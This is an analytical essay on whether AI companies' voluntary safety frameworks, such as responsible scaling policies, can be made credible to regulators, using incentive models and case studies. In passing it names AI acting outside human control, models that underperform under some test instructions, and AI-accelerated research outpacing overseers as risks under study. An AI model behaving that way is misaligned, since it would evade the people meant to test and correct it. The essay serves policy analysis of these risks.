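# Whether voluntary, capability-tied safety commitments by AI companies can be made credible to regulators

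## What capability-tied safety commitments promise

A capability-tied safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to protect a model more strongly, or to hold it back, once the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first such promise in September 2023, and most of its large competitors have since published their own. The promises are voluntary, and each company chooses which abilities count as dangerous, interprets its own test results and can revise the text. Governments have nonetheless begun to build on them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine schemes for governing advanced AI and finds that all nine ask developers for a safety framework, a document that sets out the company's dangerous-capability thresholds, tests and planned responses.

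Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, make these commitments. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting a contract. Governments and companies define the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change over time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American frontier companies, and Zhipu AI is a Chinese one.

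A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause harm on a very large scale without safeguards against misuse. Safety frameworks focus on a few: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, automating AI research, and acting outside human control. Many of these abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. For example, a model that can explain to a vaccine researcher why a culture failed can give the same explanation to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

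### From threshold to release decision

Policymakers dealing with AI risks face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave the public exposed. An if-then commitment is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by agreeing on the response before anyone knows when, or whether, it will be needed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave it its standard form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development until they are ready. People who disagree about how soon X will arrive can still sign up, because those who think it is decades away expect to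 do little more than test for it.

Biological weapons are the usual example, and the one that companies have worked out furthest. The promise starts from a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

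The developer then tests whether the model has reached the threshold. An ideal test would give determined people without expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to produce and release a pathogen, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They can ask volunteers to carry out the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in organism, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024, according to Karnofsky, they more often asked the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than guiding a real weapons project, so a model that does badly is probably some way from the threshold, but one that does well may not have reached it. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, because a model that looks weak under one set of instructions may do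 much better under another, or with extra training or tools. Some companies therefore leave a margin by acting when the tests suggest that the threshold is near.

The safeguards have to block two routes to the same harm. A user might get the dangerous advice from the product itself, perhaps by "jailbreaking" it, which means phrasing requests so that the model answers what it was trained to refuse. Or a thief might steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and remove the refusals. Anthropic's current plan for the lower threshold lists several measures against misuse, including classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users who need an exemption, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. It also lists security controls against theft. The company calls this package ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3",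 a label modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

The company may release the model if the safeguards are in place and hold up against people hired to break them. Otherwise, in Karnofsky's version of the commitment, the developer should neither deploy the model nor even store it until it can protect it, which probably means pausing development before the model reaches the threshold. Companies have already gone through the earlier steps in this sequence. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their protections that year when their own tests could not rule out that their models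 could help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*).

These cases are evidence in the companies' favour, since all three acted on doubt, before they had proof. But they are evidence only about the promise to add safeguards. Anthropic had its protections ready and launched the model with them, and Anthropic (2026) later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. A regulator learns less from this about what a company would do if the safeguards did not exist yet and a rival were about to release a model.

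### How the promises spread

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and METR published a more general proposal for such policies later the same month. The original policy specified safeguards for the nearer safety levels in some detail but left those for later levels largely undefined, because Anthropic reasoned that nobody yet knew what much stronger models would require. Anthropic hoped the policy would force its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped other companies would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top" that might lead to industry standards or laws.

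OpenAI soon imitated this approach in its Preparedness Framework, published before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind did the same in its Frontier Safety Framework the following spring. The early versions had similar outlines but differed in how tightly they bound the company. OpenAI graded each tracked risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were counted, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind defined thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels, but would choose safeguards case by case rather than fix them for each level. An outsider could in principle catch OpenAI breaking its rule by checking whether a released model had scored above medium, but had less to check under Google DeepMind's framework.

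Governments then turned the practice into an international pledge. Companies had already made looser voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Samsung, the French company Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

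Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each signatory agrees to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, check how close its models are to them, and explain how it will keep the risk below them. In the strongest clause, signatories commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

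That clause leaves much to the signatory's discretion. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its mitigations suffice. It may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains the change. It may also withhold details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, though it should still share them with trusted bodies such as its government. The commitments do not name a body to rule on breaches or set penalties for them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge at the time and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

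Only some of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments met the simplest duty, which was to publish a framework. As of December 2025, twelve companies had one, more than double the number a year earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Twenty companies had signed the commitments by then, so eight had missed a deadline that had passed ten months earlier. Six of the eight had published nothing similar. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

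Existing frameworks vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low scores to the twelve it assessed against 65 criteria. By July 2026 the largest American developers had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, and some did not make clear who inside the company could decide to stop.

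The commitments also change over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the company dropped that pause commitment in February 2026. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For the higher biological threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or steal it. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share with policymakers proposals for detecting the most likely threats. A regulator who reads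 only the threshold, without the plan listed beside it, would overestimate what Anthropic has promised.

### Who has to decide whether to believe them

No single authority supervises frontier AI companies, and the authorities that have a role differ greatly in what they can demand. Zhang and colleagues describe the European, Californian and New York rules, and CSIS covers those in Illinois.

| Authority | Instrument | What it asks of a frontier company |
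|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Companies that sign the Code write a safety framework with risk tiers before they put a model on the market; others must show equivalent compliance by different means |
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | S.B. 53, in effect since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
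| New York authorities | RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Publish and implement a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois authorities | S.B. 315, approved by mid-2026 | Similar duties, plus a mandatory third-party evaluation |
| US federal AI task force | Voluntary accord of September 2026 | Hire outside safety auditors and meet other agreed goals |

The task force is a regulator only in a loose sense. Its current work stems from an accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026. The accord's terms include independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference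 for working with AI companies over regulating them. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, which started a 120-day window for its work. It began by commissioning a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

On 3 December the task force's chairs and the company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January. Another federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests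 models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements give Washington information but no power to hold a model back, and its ability to pressure companies depends largely on the prospect of binding rules.

### What a regulator has to believe

A commitment is credible if others have reason to expect the company to keep it even when the company would gain from breaking it. For an if-then commitment, that expectation consists of three beliefs about the company.

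A regulator must believe that the company will notice when a model crosses a threshold. That depends partly on the science of testing and partly on the company's effort. A company that tests hastily, or fails to draw out what its model can do, may honestly but wrongly report that the model is safe to release under its framework.

The regulator must also believe that the company will keep its promise once it notices that a model has reached the specified capability. The company has a motive not to, because safeguards cost money and delay loses market share. A company that finds its promise too burdensome can sometimes rewrite it before having to act on it, without breaking the commitment.

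A capability-tied commitment works only if the company notices that a model has crossed the threshold and then acts as promised, so a regulator who is moderately confident of each should be less confident of both. Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the company notices a crossing at 80 per cent, and the chance that it then acts as promised also at 80 per cent. The chance that a crossing leads to the promised response is then 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why excellent testing cannot make up for a promise that the company is free to drop, and why a firm promise cannot make up for poor testing.

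Finally, the regulator must believe that a failure to keep the commitment would be discovered and would hurt the company. The company has less reason to keep its word if outsiders can't detect a breach, however heavy the fine, or if customers and investors would ignore a breach that became public. At present, much of what outsiders learn comes from the company itself. Google DeepMind, for instance, has said that it will share information with government authorities when a model reaches one of its critical levels, which helps only if the company notices that the model has reached that level.

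A penalty's design matters as well as its size. If a company is penalized only when it records that a model has crossed a capability threshold and then ignores the result, it has some reason to test less thoroughly and record fewer crossings. A regulator who wants honest measurement would have to penalize careless testing too.

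## Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

A company loses little by promising to hold back a dangerous model that does not exist yet, and the announcement may please governments, customers and the researchers it wants to hire. Keeping the promise becomes expensive later, if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. By then the company has paid for the training, and the abilities that make the model dangerous may also make it the company's most useful product, so the company has the most to lose from stopping when its promise requires it to stop.

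The company also knows better than anyone whether that time has come. Its staff run the tests, see the results first and judge what they mean. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of AI governance schemes, found in April 2026 that self-reporting was the only mechanism holding frontier companies to their commitments. Outside auditors are due to begin work under the federal accord, but they will depend on the company for most of what they see. A regulator without access to the tests cannot tell whether a model is safely below the threshold or the company did not test it thoroughly.

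When one company pauses, its competitors gain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow itself but not the others, so one that stops alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Large financial obligations add to the pressure, because a company has to keep paying them during a pause. The same paper cites an outside estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years.

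A company can break a promise to stop even if it made the promise honestly. Its executives may intend to stop when they write the policy, then later sincerely believe that stopping would give the lead to someone more reckless. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pause commitment.

### A condition for keeping the promise

Whether a company keeps its word under this pressure depends on what a breach would cost it. Let C be the cost of complying, which here means the profit the company loses by waiting. Let p be the probability that someone detects a breach, F the penalty that follows, and R the value of the reputation the company then loses, counted in sales, staff and goodwill. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

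C ≤ p(F + R)

The right-hand side is the company's expected loss from a breach. The company suffers the penalty and the damage to its reputation only if someone finds out, so p multiplies both.

Suppose the safeguards for a new model need four more months of work and each month of delay costs the company $250 million, so C is $1 billion. Suppose also that customers and investors would not punish a breach, so R is zero. If outsiders have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a breach, the penalty must be at least $10 billion to deter one, because the company expects to pay only a tenth of it on average. The table shows how the minimum penalty changes with the chance of detection and the cost of waiting.

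| Invented situation | Cost of waiting (C) | Chance of detection (p) | Smallest sufficient penalty (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company waits alone, weak outside checks | $1 billion | 10% | $10 billion |
| Company waits alone, strong outside checks | $1 billion | 80% | $1.25 billion |
| Rivals wait too, weak outside checks | $250 million | 10% | $2.5 billion |
| Rivals wait too, strong outside checks | $250 million | 80% | about $313 million |

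The law can set the penalty, F, but a penalty alone achieves little when detection is poor, because it would have to be very large to deter violations. Few legislatures would approve a $10 billion fine for releasing one model four months early, and some developers could not pay it.

Verification raises p, the chance of detection, and a given increase reduces the necessary penalty most when p is low. Going from a 10 to a 20 per cent chance halves the penalty, from $10 billion to $5 billion, while going from 70 to 80 per cent reduces it by less than $200 million. Better detection also makes the risk to a company's reputation a stronger deterrent. If a detected breach would cost the company $500 million in lost business, the penalty in the second row of the table could fall from $1.25 billion to $750 million.

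Coordinating with rivals reduces what a company loses by stopping. Customers who cannot buy a better model elsewhere will mostly wait, so the company postpones sales instead of losing them. But this works only if the rivals also stop, so each company has to decide whether to believe the others' promises.

The inequality omits factors on both sides. A company would suffer from a catastrophe that its model caused, which gives it a reason to wait even if nobody is watching. But executives may care little about a fine imposed after years of litigation, because they may have left by then. And even a large penalty for breaches doesn't deter a company from rewriting its policy before it would breach it.

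### How people and firms bind themselves

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He asked how a buyer could convince a seller that he would pay no more than $16,000 for a house that both knew was worth $20,000 to him. Saying so would not be enough, but the buyer could gain by giving up some of his freedom to pay more. He could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he would forfeit $5,000 if he paid more than $16,000. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller would have to believe him.

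Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued, because without it nobody would lend to them or sign contracts with them. An AI company whose safety policy no court will enforce is, in this respect, less able to make a believable promise than an ordinary borrower.

A company can pledge its reputation instead, but Schelling thought this worked only if outsiders could observe both the promise and the outcome. He also warned, in discussing threats, that any visible loophole or room for discretion weakens a commitment. The pause clauses in AI frameworks have many loopholes and leave companies a lot of discretion. When *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies in late 2025 on whether they would halt development if safeguards fell short, the best four scored 50 per cent and the other eight 25 per cent or less.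 Among those four, Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and xAI said that it "may" temporarily shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic, also among the four, has since withdrawn the promise that earned its score.

Schelling suggested tying a bargain to something visible when nobody can observe the conduct that matters, as an employer does by paying a salesman for sales rather than effort. A regulator can't observe whether a company takes a risk seriously, but it could check whether the company ran a named test before a given date and whether it released the model before an auditor signed off.

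Putting something valuable at stake can also support a promise. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) studies how trading partners use such "hostages" to protect a relationship in which one side could exploit the other. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) presents a simple mathematical model of the idea. One party decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour that trust. If the second party would gain by abusing it, and both know this, the first party withholds trust and both end up worse off than they could have been. The second party can prevent this by posting a hostage that it will lose if it abuses trust. In Raub's basic model, this works when the hostage is worth more to its owner than the gain from cheating. The inequality above adds a chance of escaping detection to this condition, with F and R together as the hostage.

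A hostage can be informal, as in Raub's example of an employee who buys a house near a new job, which makes leaving early expensive. An AI company could deposit money with an independent body and forfeit the deposit if it released a model without the promised safeguards. The company would probably want to keep the sum modest, because testing is uncertain and it might lose the money through an honest mistake.

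*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways governments can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for example by making a public commitment that voters will hold them to. Or they can sink costs by taking an expensive step up front, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands.

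AI companies both sink costs and try to tie their hands. They sink costs by spending on security and misuse filters, and building these safeguards early also shortens the delay when a model reaches the threshold. But this spending adds no penalty for breaking a commitment later. Companies try to tie their hands by publishing a promise to pause, which binds them only to the extent that customers, staff and governments would penalize a breach.

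A promise to stop also becomes less binding over time. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply Fearon's ideas to how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that penalties that look large today may seem trivial beside what such AI would bring, and that the people in charge may change or come to want different things as power comes within reach. Both points also apply to companies. A billion-dollar fine might restrain a developer now but mean little once its models earn that much in a week, and the executives who made a promise in 2023 may not be the ones who have to keep it.

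### Rivals who can make promises to each other

If pausing hurts a company because its competitors keep going, companies might do better by committing together. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their mathematical model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

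In one model, two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks a disaster that would wipe out its gains. In the main version of the model, skipping precautions makes a developer 50 per cent faster. If the probability of disaster is above about 78 per cent, developers take precautions without any outside pressure. Below about 33 per cent, they skip them and earn more as a group by doing so. Between those figures, developers tend to skip precautions even though all of them would do better if everyone took them.

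Han and colleagues then allowed the developers to pledge in advance to be safe. The pledge takes effect only if both accept it. A developer can refuse openly and take risks without punishment, or it can pledge and then cheat. Either the other developer or an outside institution punishes a cheat by slowing it down, but a developer that punishes also slows itself down.

They compared this arrangement with one that punishes all risk-taking, whether or not the developer has promised anything. Where the danger was low, punishing everyone suppressed risk-taking that would have left the developers better off, if the punishment was effective and put little burden on the punisher. With voluntary pledges, developers facing low danger declined to commit and took the risks. Over much of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to pledge, comply and punish those who broke their pledges. Developers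 using this strategy also dropped their precautions when a rival refused to pledge, so the rival gained no advantage over them by refusing. Unsafe development was generally rarer with pledges than with punishment alone, especially where punishing put a heavy burden on the punisher. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

This is evidence for sanctions on broken promises, but not much evidence for promises without sanctions. When punishment was inefficient, developers that pledged and then cheated began to appear. The model also assumes that the punisher detects every breach (p = 1 in the inequality), and detection is the hardest problem in practice. It covers races between only two developers at a time, although Han and colleagues expect larger races to lead to similar conclusions.

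A more serious limit for a regulator is that the model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, which is why a one-in-four chance of disaster can count as a risk worth taking. If the model also included the losses of a pandemic's victims, the range in which companies should be free to opt out would be much smaller. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, whereas AI development might be less of a race if companies shared safety benchmarks or tested one another's models.

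Fear of a shared disaster might also restrain rivals without any pledge. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examined this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* after the head of Anthropic and other AI leaders called in September 2026 for slower development. In their model, two profit-maximising companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead and lets safety research catch up. At intermediate levels either pattern can persist, so a company's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. A believable promise could then move both companies from racing to restraint.

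In this model, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. The companies in the model also know how great the danger is. Real developers disagree about that, and one that thinks the risk is small will race even if the risk is actually large.

### The early debate about regulation

Some leading supporters of the first frameworks did not think voluntary policies could replace law. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped refine the idea, argued in 2023 that a very good policy might reduce the risk about tenfold. He expected that signs of dangerous ability would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that a company with such a policy would then manage the danger or pause. But he thought that some developers would never adopt one, that nobody would adequately oversee those who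 did, and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He also thought that even a tenfold reduction could leave a risk too large for private companies to impose.

Christiano supported the policies partly because he expected them to make regulation easier, by showing legislators what companies could already do and giving critics something definite to attack. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. Some critics did expect that, objecting that a company which decides for itself when a risk is too high creates an appearance of safety, and that lobbying governments to adopt its framework lets the industry write its own rules.

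The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, an early 2024 assessment of the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, took a view between these positions. It judged the policies better than nothing and called Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's promises about testing "costly signals" of seriousness. That label is generous in Fearon's terms, since a promise to pause costs nothing until a model reaches the threshold.

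The assessment was more persuasive on the policy's weaknesses. Anthropic's next safety level applied to models that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, but the policy did not define "substantially", and a company facing expensive safeguards has a reason to interpret the word in its own favour. Anthropic had also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was recklessly developing AI. The federation thought this exception could undermine the rest of the policy if Anthropic could invoke it whenever it judged another developer reckless. It also warned that companies that looked careful might make legislation seem less urgent, and concluded that private commitments could not replace public policy.

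Later events partly supported both sides. Several governments have built safety frameworks into their rules, as Christiano hoped, so the voluntary policies evidently did not prevent legislation. But a law that requires a company to follow its own framework relies on the framework's vague wording, and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment confirmed that a company can withdraw the most important part of its framework.

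### What can hold a company without law

Most organisations are less calculating than the inequality suggests. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) observed that most people do what they say most of the time, without working out whether doing so benefits them. A company that has hired a testing team, put safety reviews into its launch schedule and trained its managers to expect them will usually carry them out. Someone would have to decide to skip a review, and colleagues would notice. But Williamson made an exception for high-stakes disturbances, when people start to act strategically. Routine is therefore good evidence that a company will run its tests on time, but weaker evidence that it will shelve its best model for four months.

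Employees may learn of a breach long before a regulator does, and they can protest, resign or talk to the press, which raises both p and R. Peter Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that after Google staff protested against a military project in 2018, the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Critics saw a 2021 contract with Israel as a retreat from that promise, and Google dismissed employees who protested against the contract. In early 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Staff pressure won a commitment that formally lasted about seven years, but could not preserve it once the company's interests had changed.

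*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models business customers, such as travel agencies, that build a supplier's AI into their services. These businesses have a reason to invest in safety themselves because they lose reputation or pay penalties when the AI gives bad advice or offends people. But these are everyday failures. A travel agency loses nothing if its supplier releases a model that could also help someone make a biological weapon, unless someone uses the model to make one.

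Investors could in principle provide all the discipline a regulator needs. With no fine and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the invented company will keep its promise if a detected breach would cost it $1.25 billion in reputation. If the company is worth $500 billion, that is 0.25 per cent of its value, an ordinary day's movement for many shares. But the share price might rise instead, because investors would learn both that the company had broken a promise and that it had brought a valuable product to market four months early.

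Courts can penalize developers even where no statute mentions safety frameworks. Wildeford notes that judges often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, a developer that does not may find it harder to defend itself after an accident. This gives voluntary practice some legal force, but only after someone has been harmed, and that force weakens if the whole industry lowers its standards together.

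Wildeford adds that public anger and the threat of government action work only if governments and the public pay attention. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites an earlier model in which AI was developed safely only when users based their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. If that is right, reputation works better alongside capable regulators than in place of them.

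A regulator can also learn from conduct that is not part of any promise. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests that trustworthiness may be easier to judge from what an organisation does in its ordinary work, or from its willingness to accept audits, than from its stated commitments. Schelling likewise thought that parties could build trust through small bargains before attempting a large one. But a good record may not predict how a company will act when it faces what Raub calls a "golden opportunity", a case in which cheating is so attractive that the prospect of future punishment does not deter it. A company can keep dozens of easy promises and still face its first such opportunity when its best model crosses a threshold and a rival is about to launch.

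## Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed

Companies generally decide whether a model has reached a threshold by collecting several kinds of evidence, from cheap to expensive, and then judging it as a whole. The company makes choices at every step, and each choice can change the conclusion.

| Step | What happens | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick tests | The model answers questions or does tasks that software can score | The questions, the score that counts as worrying, and how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance |
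| Expert red-teaming | Specialists, such as virologists, try to get dangerous help from the model | The experts, their working time, and what counts as more help than a textbook gives |
| Human trials | Volunteers attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task, some with the model and some without | The stand-in task, the volunteers' skill, and how big a difference matters |
| Judgement | Staff compare the results with the wording of the threshold | How to weigh conflicting results, and what to assume if they settle nothing |

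Even a well-run trial can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 6 of 50 complete it without. The company could report that the model raised the success rate by two-thirds, or that the trial found no statistically significant effect, because a gap of four people could easily arise by chance. Both statements would be true, and a threshold defined as "significantly" helping people does not specify which one the company should use.

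### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic reviewed its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It called the problem a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either.

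Anthropic supported a large human trial in a working laboratory but found even those results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This delay matters more when the results are reassuring. If an old model gave volunteers little help, the company still knows little about a stronger successor, whereas if the old model gave substantial help, the successor probably would too.

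Much therefore depends on what a company does when the evidence is inconclusive. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes such a case at Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of the policy. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

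The same evidence can thus put the crossing at very different dates. Anthropic had to act by May 2025 under a rule that requires a company to act unless it can show that a model is safe, but it would not have had to act even by February 2026 under a rule that requires action only once someone has shown that the model is dangerous. A regulator should check which rule a framework contains, because the rule determines whether the company must act when the evidence is ambiguous.

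### The reward for not declaring

A company that declares that its model has crossed a threshold must adopt expensive safeguards, and under a pause commitment it may have to stop. If it doesn't declare a crossing, it avoids these obligations without openly breaking any promise. So the more a framework requires at a threshold, the more the company gains by concluding that its model is still below it.

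Karnofsky reports feeling this pressure inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would reach the higher thresholds for biological weapons and AI-accelerated research within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require, at that point, security that could keep out state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect, such as releasing models only in very limited settings. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could have severely damaged the company and, in his view, would have done the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

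A regulator should treat Karnofsky as an interested witness, because he wanted to remove the pause commitment and his account supports that change. But he was also admitting something awkward about his own employer, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

This pressure can affect the result even if nobody lies. Staff may accept a reassuring test at once but look for flaws in an alarming one and run it again. Suppose a test has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the company runs up to three such tests, each independent of the others, and stops as soon as one clears the model, that chance rises to about 49 per cent. Each test may be honest, so a regulator who sees only the last one would not notice anything wrong. This is a reason to ask companies to list their tests in advance and report all of them.

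An escape clause does not remove the problem. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that a company using such a clause to keep going would have a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

The main counterevidence is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took precautions in 2025 without waiting for proof that a threshold had been crossed, whereas companies ruled by this incentive would have waited. But those cases support trusting a company's measurements only when it can respond without much disruption. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic could have faced years of delay at the higher thresholds.

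Anthropic itself also noticed a drawback to adding safeguards while still uncertain whether a threshold had been crossed. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it could tell them only that it had been unable to rule out the danger, which made a weak case for action across the industry.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

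Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend heavily on how it is defined, as with Anthropic's threshold for AI research. That threshold addresses the concern that AI systems might take over so much of the work of developing AI that progress becomes too fast for the safeguards and the people supposed to oversee it.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for models that could automate or accelerate AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. A model would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. As Williams and Freund explain, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress,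 at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already been interpreting the higher threshold this way, so in effect the change removed the lower threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

By then Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the lower threshold. In its first risk report, also from February, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. But the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of independent work, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic therefore relied on other evidence, including a survey of its staff. METR noted that one respondent had never directly answered whether the model was likely to become a drop-in replacement for a junior colleague within three months. Such surveys are also imprecise. When Anthropic asked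 16 employees how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, the answers ranged from 30 to 700 per cent.

The version in force since July 2026 is more detailed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of improvement across the company's models, and has three parts:

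- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

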